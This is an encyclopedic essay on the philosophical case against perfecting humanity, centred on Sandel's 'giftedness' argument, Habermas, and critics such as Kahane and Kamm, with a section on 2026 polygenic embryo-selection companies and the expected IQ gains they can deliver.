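# Life as a gift, unchosen goods, and the case against perfecting humanity

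## Chance and choice in making people and societies

The case against perfecting humanity is a group of arguments in moral philosophy about what people lose when they choose things that chance used to settle, such as a child's talents. The two best-known versions appeared in the early 2000s and concerned genetic engineering. Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher at Harvard, argued that treating talents and children as gifts protects humility and solidarity and keeps responsibility bearable, and that parents who design their children give this up. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist, argued that a person whom others designed could not fully see himself as the author of his own life. Software now ranks embryos, picks the videos a child watches and suggests whom an adult might date, so the same worries arise even without genetic engineering.

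Much of this literature depends on a distinction between therapy, which cures or prevents disease, and enhancement, which aims to raise a human capacity above what health requires. A student with attention deficit disorder who takes a stimulant to get through class is receiving therapy, while a healthy classmate who takes the same pill to study all night is seeking enhancement. Other cases are less clear. In 1990 the pediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost described two boys who were both expected to grow to about 160 cm, one because a brain tumor had left him deficient in growth hormone and the other because his parents were short. Growth hormone injections would be therapy for the first boy and enhancement for the second, but it is hard to say why the first has the better claim to them. Critics of the distinction cite cases like this. Its defenders can answer that it may still classify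 easy cases, such as choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ, which is clearly enhancement.

The natural lottery is the unchosen distribution of talents, health and dispositions at birth. John Rawls made the phrase familiar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Two children with the same parents and the same upbringing can differ widely, one having perfect pitch and the other asthma. "Lottery" is close to literal here, since each parent passes on a randomly shuffled half of their genes, with a different shuffle for each child.

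An AI-optimized future is a society in which AI systems steer most outcomes toward a chosen standard of what is good. No such society exists, but a small everyday example of this steering would be a navigation app that spreads drivers across the roads to shorten the average trip. If AI systems also determined which school a child attends, which job offers reach an adult and which strangers meet, all by one standard of success, chance would have much less effect on how a life goes.

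### Where the debate came from

In November 2001 President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics, a panel of scientists, physicians, lawyers and philosophers chaired by the physician and ethicist Leon Kass. Sandel was a member from 2002 to 2005. The council first studied cloning and stem cells, then the use of biotechnology on people who are not ill, and it published a long report on the second subject, *Beyond Therapy*, in October 2003. Sandel wrote a discussion paper on enhancement for the council and reused many of its ideas in "The Case against Perfection", an essay published in *The Atlantic* in April 2004. He published a short book with the same title in 2007. Its last chapter defends research on embryonic stem cells. Sandel does not think that an embryo is a person, so his objection to designing children cannot depend on that claim.

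Habermas took up the subject in response to a German dispute over whether to allow genetic testing of embryos and the import of stem cells. He lectured on it in 2001 and published the lectures in German that year; the English translation, *The Future of Human Nature*, came out in 2003. In the German subtitle, he asks whether we are on the way to a "liberal eugenics". States decided who should have children under the older eugenics, whereas under the liberal kind parents decide and buy what they want on a market. A market of roughly that kind existed by the time Habermas died on March 14, 2026, at the age of 96.

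### What parents can buy in late 2026

When Sandel and Habermas wrote, clinics could already test embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF) for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis or Huntington's. Intelligence and height, by contrast, depend on thousands of genetic variants, most with a tiny effect. To predict such a trait, researchers measure it in a large number of people, compare their DNA to estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the trait, and sum the estimates for a new genome to get a polygenic score.

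A company scores the DNA of a couple's IVF embryos, without editing it, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. According to a May 2026 NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), the American company Orchid Health calculates only health risks, while Herasight adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics also covers eye color, baldness, acne and left-handedness. One industry source told NPR that the customers are people who "don't want to simply roll the dice". Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that some Silicon Valley parents will pay upwards of $50,000 for IQ screening, according to a summary by the Center for Genetics and Society (2025), an advocacy group critical of the trade. National rules do little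 to limit the trade. British clinics are not allowed to offer the scoring, but British couples send their embryos' raw data to American firms, the *Guardian* found in a report included in the Center's December 2025 list.

Professional bodies oppose selecting embryos by polygenic score. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called even screening for disease risk unproven and advised clinics not to offer it. The committee placed selection for traits such as intelligence outside reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, in a statement approved in November 2023 and quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, took the position that the testing "should not be offered at this time".

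Most of the doctors' reasons concern evidence. The scores are based mostly on DNA from adults of European descent, who grew up in conditions that today's embryos will not meet. One gene can affect several traits, so parents who select for one trait may get another they did not want. And a large relative reduction in risk can be tiny in absolute terms. In the ASRM committee's example, selection might cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but since only about 0.34% of Americans have the disease, that is a reduction of 0.12 percentage points.

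### The arithmetic of ten embryos

How much of the lottery does a buyer get to choose? For IQ a short formula gives a fair estimate. With ten embryos, the expected advantage of the top-scoring one over one picked at random is about

1.54 × 15 × √(R²/2) IQ points.

R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score accounts for. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, the usual measure of how far people spread around the average. We divide by two because children of the same parents differ less in their genes than strangers do, and the variance of the score among them is about half the variance in the population. The 1.54 comes from statistics tables and is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve that the highest of ten random draws will lie, on average.

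Take R² = 0.1. Half of that is 0.05, its square root is about 0.224, and multiplying by 15 and by 1.54 gives roughly 5 points. The lowest of ten embryos lies on average as far below the middle as the highest lies above it, so the expected gap between best and worst is twice the gain, or about 10 points. Other values of R² and other numbers of embryos (which change the 1.54) give these expected gains over a random embryo:

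| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

Going from ten embryos to twenty raises the gain by about a fifth, while doubling R² raises it by about two fifths. Better polygenic scores therefore raise the gain more than extra embryos do, and the scores have been improving. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated the average gain with the technology then available at about 2.5 IQ points.

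Nucleus now advertises a much larger number. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced on X that the company's newest model could "optimize" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). The figure comes from a technical document of September 2026, in which the company compared the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos and expected them to differ by 14.3 points, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Parents could easily mistake this for the gain they should expect from the test, but the top embryo's expected advantage over an average one is half as large, about 7.2 points. The smaller figure is the one that matters to a buyer, because nobody who skips the test would deliberately implant the lowest-scoring embryo.

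The company's calculations are consistent, though this doesn't show that its inputs are reliable. Its model accounts for about 19% of the variation in cognitive scores, and using R² = 0.19 in the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points and a gap of 14.2.

One assumption, often false, is that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post comparing the companies, points out that some early scores had partly picked up the genes of well-off ethnic groups, or of families who did well for social reasons. Such a score is much less useful for telling two brothers apart than for telling rich families from poor ones. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. This is the right kind of test, but all the siblings were of European ancestry.

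Halving the variance also assumes that people pair up without regard to the trait. In a post that InfoVaticana reported, the computational biologist Lior Pachter objected that they plainly do not for cognitive traits. He was disputing the company's figure of 10.8 points, its expected gap for five embryos. When clever people marry each other, more of the variation lies between families and less within them, and one couple's embryos differ only within the family. If the parents' scores correlated at 0.2, the gain of 7.1 points would shrink modestly, to about 6.4. A lower R² would reduce it more. Komando cites an outside analysis that put the edge over an average embryo nearer 5 points, which for ten embryos means an R² a little under 0.1.

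A couple may also not have ten embryos to choose from. The ASRM committee noted that many IVF cycles yield too few for a ranking to matter, and the embryo with the best score may fail to implant. A couple with two usable embryos can expect only 2.6 points, even if everything Nucleus reports about its model is right.

These figures are all averages, and the result for any one child may differ. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as older studies suggest, Nucleus's figures imply that a child from the top-ranked embryo would outscore a child from a randomly picked one roughly seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. No one has yet checked any of this on children born after such a selection. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ, height, eye color and disease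 risk, as reported in The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal.

Parents in late 2026 can pay to tilt the natural lottery by creating several embryos and choosing the one that looks best, which raises the child's expected IQ by a few points. Every embryo still gets its genes from the two of them, so selection cannot give a child a variant that neither parent carries unless a new mutation happens to produce it.

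### Editing, and the question it leaves open

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Research on editing human embryos has continued in the lab. The *New York Times* reported what it called the first precise edit of human embryo genes, in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) listed for early June 2026. By July, the Center noted, some embryo researchers were discussing uses in reproduction despite bans and safety risks (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). Designing a trait like intelligence is still far off, because it is influenced by thousands of genetic variants that each have a very small effect. An editor would have to know which variants to change and then change a great many of them safely.

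The philosophers did not worry too early. Some objections to embryo selection do depend on the state of the technique, and the doctors' complaints about accuracy would lapse if the scores became accurate. Others depend on the embryo. Catholic teaching condemns the practice because parents discard the embryos they reject, an objection that does not apply where there are no embryos. But the ASRM committee also raised a different kind of worry, that parents who have seen a score may bring the child up to fit it, encouraging some pursuits and closing off others. An AI tutor that forecast a four-year-old's abilities could lead parents to do the same.

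It is harder to tell whether Sandel's and Habermas's arguments extend beyond genetics. Sandel objects to a wish for mastery, which a parent can have with or without access to DNA. Habermas puts more weight on the genome itself, which others fix before the child can object. If the wrong in designing a child lies in choosing the child's genes, then objecting to an AI that arranges upbringing, encounters and social order requires separate arguments. If it lies in one party controlling what another would otherwise have received by chance, the existing arguments may apply more strongly to AI than they ever did to a clinic, because software can keep choosing for a person long after birth.

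## What it means to call life a gift

Sandel's objection to designing children rests on what he calls the giftedness of life. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, his discussion paper for the president's council, Sandel (2002) wrote that people who acknowledge this giftedness see their abilities as "not wholly our own doing, nor even fully ours", however hard they work at them. They also accept that some things in the world are not "open to any use we may desire or devise". The word refers to both a fact and an attitude toward it. A concert pianist may have practiced for thirty years, but she did not give herself her hearing or her long fingers. The attitude is to remember this and be humbler for it.

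The unbidden is a wider idea. It covers whatever comes to a person without their choice or control, such as perfect pitch or a hailstorm. It can also be predictable. In *Mastery Without Mystery*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) gives the example of the sunrise, which everybody expects but nobody controls. Sandel tends not to distinguish the unbidden from the unpredictable, and he treats openness to the unbidden as nearly the same as appreciating a gift. Much of the criticism of his argument comes from distinguishing these ideas.

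### May and the strangeness of children

The phrase "openness to the unbidden" comes from William F. May, a theologian who sat on the President's Council on Bioethics with Sandel. May had the idea before the phrase. At the council's first session on human cloning, on January 17, 2002, Kass asked the members what they valued about the ordinary way of having children. According to the transcript, *Human Cloning 1* (2002), May answered that birth contains an "element of the strange". He said parents expect a Gerber baby "and then we get this prune", and he called a child an immigrant from the future. His elder son looked so much like him that a friend burst out laughing on meeting the boy, but May said there was still something strange in the birth.

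Stephen Carter, another member, said that the thought of made-to-order children reminded him of school segregation, because both come from wanting to be around people like oneself. He called this an instinct, not a reasoned position. Rebecca Dresser wondered whether they were all assuming that genes settle who a person is, since a clone might turn out quite unlike the original. Carter replied that he didn't believe this, but that the desire to manipulate genes was revealing even if the attempt failed. Sandel later made a similar argument, finding the fault in the parents' attitude rather than in what happens to the child.

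When Sandel wrote his paper that December, he credited May with the phrase and called it "closely akin" to his own appreciation of life as a gift. He also adopted May's distinction between two kinds of parental love. Accepting love affirms the child as she is, and transforming love seeks her well-being, so a parent who is open to the unbidden may still insist on piano practice. In the closing part of the 2004 essay, available in Macmillan's *The Case against Perfection*, Sandel quotes May's warning that accepting love alone "slides into indulgence and finally neglect", while transforming love alone "badgers and finally rejects".

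May also did not think that openness ruled out most biotechnology. In a talk covered by Portugal Resident's *Learning to love human imperfections*, he said that cloning a child would profoundly alter parenthood, which asks us to accept "the genetically strange". But he had been one of a minority of seven council members who voted to permit research on cloned embryos under firm regulation.

### Three claims in one word

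When Sandel says that our powers are gifts, he is making at least three claims:

1. Our talents and powers are not wholly our own doing.
2. We may not use or change them in any way we like.
3. We owe gratitude or reverence for them.

Only the claim that our talents are not wholly our own doing is obviously true. In *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2011) argues that no technology could make it false, because "it requires talent to create talent". Someone who engineers a better memory for herself must already be able to want one, judge that it is worth having, and bring it about.

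But if the fact is so secure, enhancement can't destroy it. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher whom Hauskeller discusses, objected that even in a world full of biomedical enhancements, people would control so little that we need not fear a "giftedness shortage". Hauskeller replies that people could stop appreciating a fact that remains true. That is possible, but it makes the argument a prediction about psychology, and neither side offers evidence about how parents who choose embryos come to feel. The prediction is less plausible for the children. Sandel worries that bioengineering would make the myth of the "self-made man" come true, but a girl whose parents picked her embryo for its IQ score did no more to earn her intelligence than any other girl.

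Hauskeller, who is defending Sandel, admits that the restriction on use doesn't follow from the fact that we didn't make our talents. If Sandel means that we can't change some things, nobody needs to be told to leave them alone. If he means that we ought not to change our talents, he needs a stronger reason than "we didn't make them". A woman who inherits a house did nothing to build it and may still knock down a wall. Ordinary gifts also count against Sandel's remark that our powers are not "even fully ours", since a present normally belongs to the person who receives it.

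Sandel's best support for a restriction comes from farm animals. If breeders could remove the gene that makes chickens want to roam, hens would live contentedly in small cages and suffer less. Many people would still recoil, and Sandel thinks they could only be responding to the idea that life, even animal life, is a gift and not ours to remake without limit. The example suggests some limit, but less clearly one that has to do with gifts. One could instead say that roaming is part of a good life for a chicken, and that a hen who no longer wants to roam has lost something.

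Readers disagree about how strict Sandel means to be. Crooked Timber's review, *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), says his official aim is to explain an unease about enhancement, but that it is hard to read the book without thinking he wants a ban wherever one could feasibly work. Hauskeller reads him more mildly, as advising against enhancement because people who lose the sense of giftedness lose part of a good human life.

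Gratitude doesn't follow from the fact that we didn't cause our own existence either, since people don't cause earthquakes and aren't grateful for them all. Nor would gratitude by itself forbid improvement, since a student can be deeply thankful for her grandfather's violin and still put better strings on it.

### Gifts without a giver

Sandel writes of talents as gifts "for which we are indebted", which raises the question of whom we are indebted to. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whom Hauskeller quotes, objected that gifts require a giver and that "nature offers no likely suspects". Parents are poor candidates too, because in ordinary reproduction they start a process they hardly control.

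Sandel had conceded in 2002 that his idea was "in part, a religious sensibility", but insisted that it reached beyond religion. Paul Lauritzen, who reviewed the book for Commonweal, reported Sandel's reply to the worry that a gift requires a giver: even strident secularists speak of an athlete's or a musician's gifts, and they may mean only that some talents exceed our control. People do talk this way, but secular speakers mean very little by it. A sportswriter who calls a sprinter gifted means that training alone does not explain her speed, not that she owes anyone thanks for it or that altering her muscles would be wrong.

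Hauskeller asks what makes something a gift. It must be good for the person who gets it, or at least seem so. She has not earned it and had no right to demand it. Unlike a loan, it is hers to keep, though she ought to take care of it and will often want to give something in turn, not necessarily to the giver. Children who value what their parents did for them tend to pass some of it on to their own children, and blood donors give to patients they will never meet. On this account a gift does not need a giver. Hauskeller cites the bumper sticker "Thank God I'm an atheist!", and people do feel grateful for their health or for being able to walk without having anyone in mind.

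He also makes a bolder claim, that gratitude for life is more basic than gratitude to people, and that we could not feel the second without the first. He believes this mainly because he can't imagine a real community whose members sincerely thanked each other but never felt grateful to be alive. But he grants that the reverse, a community grateful to the universe but never to each other, is probably impossible too. If neither feeling can exist without the other, we can't tell from this which is more basic.

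I think Hauskeller is right that gratitude without a giver is real and common, but it is harder to defend the claim that anyone owes such gratitude. Someone who survives a plane crash may feel grateful for the rest of her life, but if no one saved her, she would wrong no one by forgetting about it. Kahane goes further and regards the thought that we literally owe gratitude for what nobody gave us as a kind of idolatry, because it treats an impersonal universe as if it were a person.

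Anantharaman (2025), in *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism*, considers who might have given us our abilities. If my parents gave me mine, then perhaps I may not enhance myself, but they may enhance me. If my political community did, it could decide by vote who gets which enhancement. Only a divine giver could rule out enhancement for everyone, because any other giver leaves some person or group entitled to enhance. Even then, the answer depends on the religion. On a Hindu or Buddhist view of reincarnation, the abilities I was born with result from my conduct in earlier lives, and an enhanced body could be another result of that conduct. Anantharaman concludes that Sandel's claim needs particular religious doctrines, and objects to pressing such claims on people who can reasonably reject them.

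This argument depends on givers keeping some authority over what they have given, and usually they don't. An aunt who gives her nephew a bicycle has no right to repaint it a year later. She was free to choose which bicycle to buy, though, and parents who select an embryo are also choosing before they give. So the argument is strong against Sandel on embryo selection and weaker on altering a child who is already born.

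Even if life is a gift from God, Sandel's conclusion would follow only if God disapproved of people improving what they receive. But God might want them to improve it. Locke (2020) reports in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* that some theologians see responsible gene editing as a way of joining God as co-creator.

He can avoid all this by dropping the giver's wishes and arguing, as Hauskeller does on his behalf, only from what happens to people who no longer see their lives as gifts. An atheist can accept that version, but it no longer supports a prohibition. It only describes a loss, which parents may decide is worth accepting for a healthier or cleverer child.

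### What one person did not choose, and what nobody chose

Kahane calls an event unbidden relative to someone if that person did not choose it, and "absolutely unbidden" if it happens independently of anyone's agency. If a speaker cancels a talk, the cancellation is unbidden relative to the organizers but not absolutely, because the speaker chose it. No child chooses her own genes, so they are always unbidden relative to her. Ordinary conception differs from embryo selection because her parents do not choose her genes either. Anything a clinic or software selects for a person who had no say is also unbidden relative to that person, but not absolutely.

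Kahane argues that Sandel's idea of the unbidden fits religion badly, though critics often suspect it is covertly religious. If God exists, everything that happens has its source in some agent, so nothing is absolutely unbidden. The shuffling of genes at conception would look like chance to the parents but would be part of a plan. Only a universe without God contains things that occur for no purpose. So if there is value in being open to the absolutely unbidden, it is a distinctly atheist value, which we can fully realize only if God does not exist.

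Kahane's historical example is the Moravian Church, an evangelical Protestant movement that used to draw lots to make important decisions, including whether a couple should marry. The Moravians believed that the lots expressed God's good will, so on his account they were submitting to a choice rather than to chance.

A theist could resist this by saying that perhaps God made a world with real chance in it and left some outcomes open, much as a father may let his children play a dice game without deciding who wins. Kahane holds that some agent would still be ultimately responsible for everything. That may be so in the sense that God could have stepped in, but God would have allowed those outcomes without choosing them, just as the father does not choose the winner.

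Sandel also probably does not need the absolute version. May's parents, startled by the prune, are open to something that *they* did not choose, and their experience is the same whether or not God chose it. Kahane himself says that other people's wills already show us the limits of our own. He thinks that if parents learn openness, they learn it mainly from the child's developing will, and hardly at all from the suspense over eye color. That is close to what May said about strangers. It also suggests that embryo selection threatens May's idea less than Sandel supposes, since a child with a few extra expected IQ points will still have a will of her own. Kahane thinks that fully appreciating something outside ourselves also requires facing a vast universe with no purpose at all, but neither May nor Sandel asked that of parents.

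The distinction is a bigger problem for Sandel's pairing of the unbidden with the gift. Gratitude makes sense when there is a giver, but then somebody intended the gift, and it is unbidden only for the person who receives it. If nobody intended it, there is nobody to thank. Sandel wants to keep the gratitude we would owe a giver while making an argument that doesn't depend on there being one.

Kahane also doubts that ordinary reproduction was ever very unbidden. People choose their partners, use contraception to time their children, and expect the children to resemble them. We could leave much more to chance, for instance by assigning spouses at random, and no one thinks that parents love their children less well because we don't. He adds that keeping chance on purpose would itself be a form of control. Sandel would have to explain why the amount of chance we had in 2002 was the right amount.

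### Smallpox, vaccines and old age

Within a month of the council's discussion, Kass (2003) raised the best-known objection in *Beyond Therapy*, a paper whose title the council reused for its report. He agreed with Sandel about the attitude of the enhancers but pointed out that nature's gifts also include smallpox, malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The gene for Huntington's disease is as unchosen as perfect pitch. We cannot decide whether to accept, train, medicate or fight something just from knowing that it came to us unasked.

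Hauskeller answers that Kass has confused the gifted with the merely given. A gift has to be good, so smallpox was never one. He allows exceptions. The actor Michael J. Fox, for example, has called his Parkinson's disease a gift because of where it led him. Hauskeller's reply deals with the smallpox example, but it concedes most of Kass's point. We have to know what is good before we can know what is a gift, so we can't use giftedness to decide what to keep and what to change. A parent who thinks a poor memory is bad can say that it was never a gift either.

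Hauskeller would reply that an ordinary memory may be good in itself, even if a better one is possible. He quotes Nick Bostrom, an advocate of enhancement, who imagines future music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. Hauskeller finds it implausible that Mozart is great only because we have nothing better, and he fears that people who dwell on what could be better will come to despise what is good. Some surely would, but a person can love Mozart and still hope for a greater composer, and parents can delight in a child while wishing that she found reading easier.

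Kass would repair the argument differently. He notes that "given" can mean bestowed, but it can also mean fixed, as in the givens of a mathematical proof, a sense Sandel leaves out. Each species has its own nature. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanize him, and turning him into something more than a man might too. On this view, we should respect human nature, but only the parts of it that are good.

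Locke also objects that the argument proves too much. If gene editing weakens our sense of life as a gift, vaccinations and caesarean births should too, since they also replace luck with human control. Yet almost nobody wants to give them up. Anyone who accepts them but rejects gene editing has to explain the difference.

Sandel argues that medicine "does not desecrate nature but honors it" because healing the sick or injured lets a child's natural capacities flourish rather than overriding them. A caesarean clearly fits this account, since it gets the child safely into the world and leaves her capacities as they were. Vaccines fit less obviously, because a vaccinated child was not ill and gains a resistance that healthy children otherwise lack, but Sandel counts preventing illness along with curing it. He uses the same idea to defend embryonic stem-cell research, which aims to restore normal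 functioning. Lauritzen, however, sees a tension between Sandel's resistance to mastery and his willingness to destroy embryos for medical ends.

Lowering the risk of a disease below the normal range is a harder case. He Jiankui attempted this in 2018 by trying to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter cells. He wanted healthy embryos to grow into people with a resistance that few humans have. Leaving aside the danger of what he did, his aim seems to pass Sandel's test for the same reason vaccines do. Yet a couple who rank ten embryos by their risk of heart disease control as much about who will be born as a couple who rank them by IQ. If the wish to control birth is the problem, it is unclear why it stops being one when parents want to prevent heart disease.

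Sandel could say that the parents' aim makes the difference, and that sparing a child an illness is different from fitting her to their ambitions. That is plausible, but some changes serve both aims. Suppose people who start out with better memories take longer to show signs of dementia. An edit that improved memory would then prevent disease by raising a capacity above what health requires, so it would both pass and fail the test.

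Slowing aging is an even harder case. Sandel's 2002 paper lists the search for ways to extend the human lifespan among the practices that make people uneasy. But the risk of cancer and Alzheimer's disease rises steeply with age, so a drug that slowed aging would probably prevent a great deal of illness. It also wouldn't have to give people new abilities. A woman of ninety-five who could still read small print and climb stairs would be using the eyes and legs she was born with, which seems a clear case of letting natural capacities flourish.

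One could answer, as Kass does, that decline is as natural as eyesight. His deepest reason for finding the distinction between therapy and enhancement of little use is that even a healthy body wears out. In a passage that appears in First Things' *More Cornerite Eugenics Apologetics*, he says that a flourishing life has seasons, and that we have our closest relationships only because we are born, grow old and die. Hauskeller adds that dying makes room for others to receive the gift of life, whereas those who seek immortality want to keep the world for themselves. This argument has some force against living forever but much less against fifteen more good years, after which a person still makes room. Kass admits that it would be hard to object to one person choosing three extra healthy decades, and worries more about what would follow if everyone did.

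Kass also gives cases in which restoring a natural function seems dubious, such as enabling women to bear children after menopause or men of sixty to keep playing professional ice hockey. So the appeal to natural capacities needs an account of which parts of our nature are worth keeping, and for how long. Kahane doubts that a secular thinker can provide one, because natural selection favored reproduction, not our good. He adds that anyone who had a natural order to follow wouldn't need to appeal to the unbidden. The same seems true of giftedness. If Kass is right that growing old is good for us, that is already a reason to refuse the drug, and it would be just as good a reason if someone had designed us to age.

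## Humility and the wish for mastery

Sandel could give up everything he says about gifts and still object to the character of the people who want to redesign them. A common worry about enhancement is that it leaves people with too little agency. If a batter hits seventy home runs on steroids, we start to admire his pharmacist instead of him. In his *Atlantic* essay Sandel sees some truth in this but thinks that the deeper danger is the opposite. He calls it hyperagency, a "Promethean aspiration to remake nature, including human nature" to suit our purposes and desires. (Prometheus, in Greek myth, stole fire from the gods.) The argument has four steps:

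1. Enhancing ourselves or our children expresses a drive to mastery.
2. That drive is a vice.
3. Acting on it weakens humility in parents, and eventually in society.
4. So we have a reason not to enhance.

The conclusion might follow even without the claim about humility. If it is bad to act from a bad disposition, a couple who pick an embryo for its IQ score have a reason not to do so, even if they turn out to be wonderful parents. Sandel seems to believe this, since he writes that the drive for mastery would "disfigure the relation between parent and child" even if it didn't make parents tyrants. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, observes that Sandel rests his case almost exclusively on the attitude that enhancement expresses. But Sandel also predicts how people will change once choosing traits is routine, and evidence could show that prediction is wrong.

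### Accepting and transforming love

Sandel wants parents to balance what May calls accepting love and transforming love, rather than leave their children as they find them. He thinks ambitious parents get carried away with transforming. In his 2002 paper, Sandel quotes May's comparison of these parents to the ancient Gnostics, "who despised the given world". May also saw a parallel between the two kinds of love and science, which involves both beholding nature and molding it.

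May spoke from the audience at a debate between Sandel and the molecular biologist Lee Silver, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *The Pursuit of Perfection*. He quoted E. B. White's remark that he woke every morning torn between reforming the world and enjoying it, which made it hard to plan the day. May thought American parents lean toward reform. He credited the poet W. H. Auden with one explanation, that many families came to the country to give their children a better life and so expect the children to surpass them.

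If the fault is transforming love without enough acceptance, the objection is not limited to genetic enhancement. Sandel told the audience that high-pressure child-rearing is objectionable "on the same grounds" as genetic design. Defenders of enhancement often use the same comparison to argue the opposite, that parents who may buy tutors and tennis camps should be free to buy better genes too. Sandel's examples of high-pressure child-rearing included Richard Williams, who reportedly planned the tennis careers of his daughters Venus and Serena before they were born, and a Manhattan firm that charged $32,995 for two years of help with college admissions. He judged American football in the same way. The average weight of Super Bowl offensive linemen had risen from 248 pounds in 1972 to 304, which he attributed mostly to huge amounts of food.

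This makes Sandel consistent, but it leaves him with little to say against embryo selection in particular. A couple might implant the top-scoring of ten embryos and later let their daughter quit the violin, while their neighbors conceive in the ordinary way and make theirs practice four hours a day. By Sandel's standard, the neighbors probably have the worse attitude. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, in a 2008 *Lancet* article quoted in Macmillan's *The Case against Perfection*, concluded that the critics oppose a style of parenting rather than a particular means of shaping children. Kahane adds that if shallow values are the problem, we should try to change them instead of forbidding a technology. Sandel's objection to the technology therefore requires that it make those values worse, which depends on his prediction about humility.

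### What people who enhance are after

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm questioned whether enhancement has to express a drive to mastery. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, sets out the argument of Kamm's 2005 article "Is There a Problem with Enhancement?". A person may want mastery as a means to something else, as one end among several, or as her only end. Parents who want their daughter to have a good memory may want control only as a means to her good, and so affirm something outside their own will. Someone who enjoys control for its own sake can still welcome good things that come unsought. For example, a gardener who plans every flower bed may be delighted by a poppy that seeded itself.

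Only a person who wants nothing but mastery looks much like Sandel's Prometheus, and Kamm thinks that even this person may be doing nothing wrong. Her example is a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness purely to master nature. He may not be admirable, but he is certainly allowed to do the research.

Motives may matter more in a family than in a laboratory, since children care a great deal about why their parents do things, while blind patients have little reason to care why a scientist cured them. Even so, Sandel's conclusion doesn't follow, because a bad motive would count against enhancement itself only if nobody could enhance from a better one. Suppose a son visits his mother in the hospital only to stay in her will. She has good reason to be hurt, but he should change his motive and keep visiting. Similarly, parents who want a clever child for a bad reason should find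 a better reason or drop the wish.

Kurtulmuş reports that Sandel, in his 2007 book, replied to Kamm that he had never said people who enhance are "necessarily motivated by a desire for mastery". He was concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". This reply gives up the first premise as a claim about each act of enhancement, but Sandel can still make it about the practice as a whole.

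Sandel had already moved in this direction in the debate with Silver. The moderator, the columnist E. J. Dionne, asked about a father who says he wants a taller child for health reasons but secretly wants a basketball player. Sandel answered that it would depend on which reasons came to dominate the practice, and that we often have to judge hidden motives, as when a politician defends a tax cut. So two families could buy the same treatment and only one would show the attitude he objects to.

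Janet Rowley, a geneticist on the president's council, objected to Sandel's suggestion that genetic engineering grew out of a resolve to master nature. She said the discoveries behind it were haphazard and nobody in the 1940s knew where the study of DNA would lead. Sandel agreed about the scientists but thought that something in the wider culture had given their work momentum. He cited Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who wrote in the late 1960s that humans could be the agents of "a whole new pitch of evolution". But a whole culture's motive is hard to establish, and one enthusiastic article is weak evidence of it.

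Sandel also gives two accounts of why people seek enhancement. One is hubris. The other is social pressure, as when he describes steroids and stimulants as "a bid for compliance" with a competitive society. In the 2007 reply he went further and called changing our nature to fit the world "the deepest form of disempowerment". Silver's story fits this second account better. He said he disliked the competition among parents but felt forced to put his daughter through a $1,000 SAT course because most other parents were doing the same. A mother who buys an embryo score for that reason is giving in to pressure more than seeking mastery.

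May offered a way to reconcile the two. He had once heard a psychiatrist say that very controlling people are out of control in their controlling. That may be true of some parents, but for those who are mainly frightened, making the competition less harsh would help more than telling them to be humble.

Kurtulmuş thinks the worry about disempowerment is really about identity. He argues that nobody could be open to every possible enhancement and remain a person, and that some enhancements disturb us partly because we would no longer be ourselves after them. This is a sensible warning for an adult considering changes to her own character, but it applies less to embryo selection, because an embryo has no character yet.

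### When refusing to accept is right

Sandel's second premise is that the drive to mastery is a vice. Part of that drive is an unwillingness to accept what we find in ourselves, but this is not always a fault. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, imagines a man called Smith who has some bad motives, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violence when mildly provoked. A pill would weaken these emotions without side effects, and Smith would take it freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas agrees with Sandel that Smith is unwilling to accept the given, but he thinks this is the right attitude toward bad motives like Smith's.

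Sandel could answer that Smith only wants to become decent, and that the vice is craving to improve what is already good. But then unwillingness to accept is not itself the vice. We have to know how good something is before we can say whether someone should accept it, and the same problem arose in deciding which traits are gifts.

Smith also differs from a parent, because he is changing only himself. When parents refuse to accept a boy's shyness, he may notice and be hurt. A couple ranking embryos do not yet have a child to accept or reject, so they can fail to show accepting love only later, by making their love depend on the traits they paid for.

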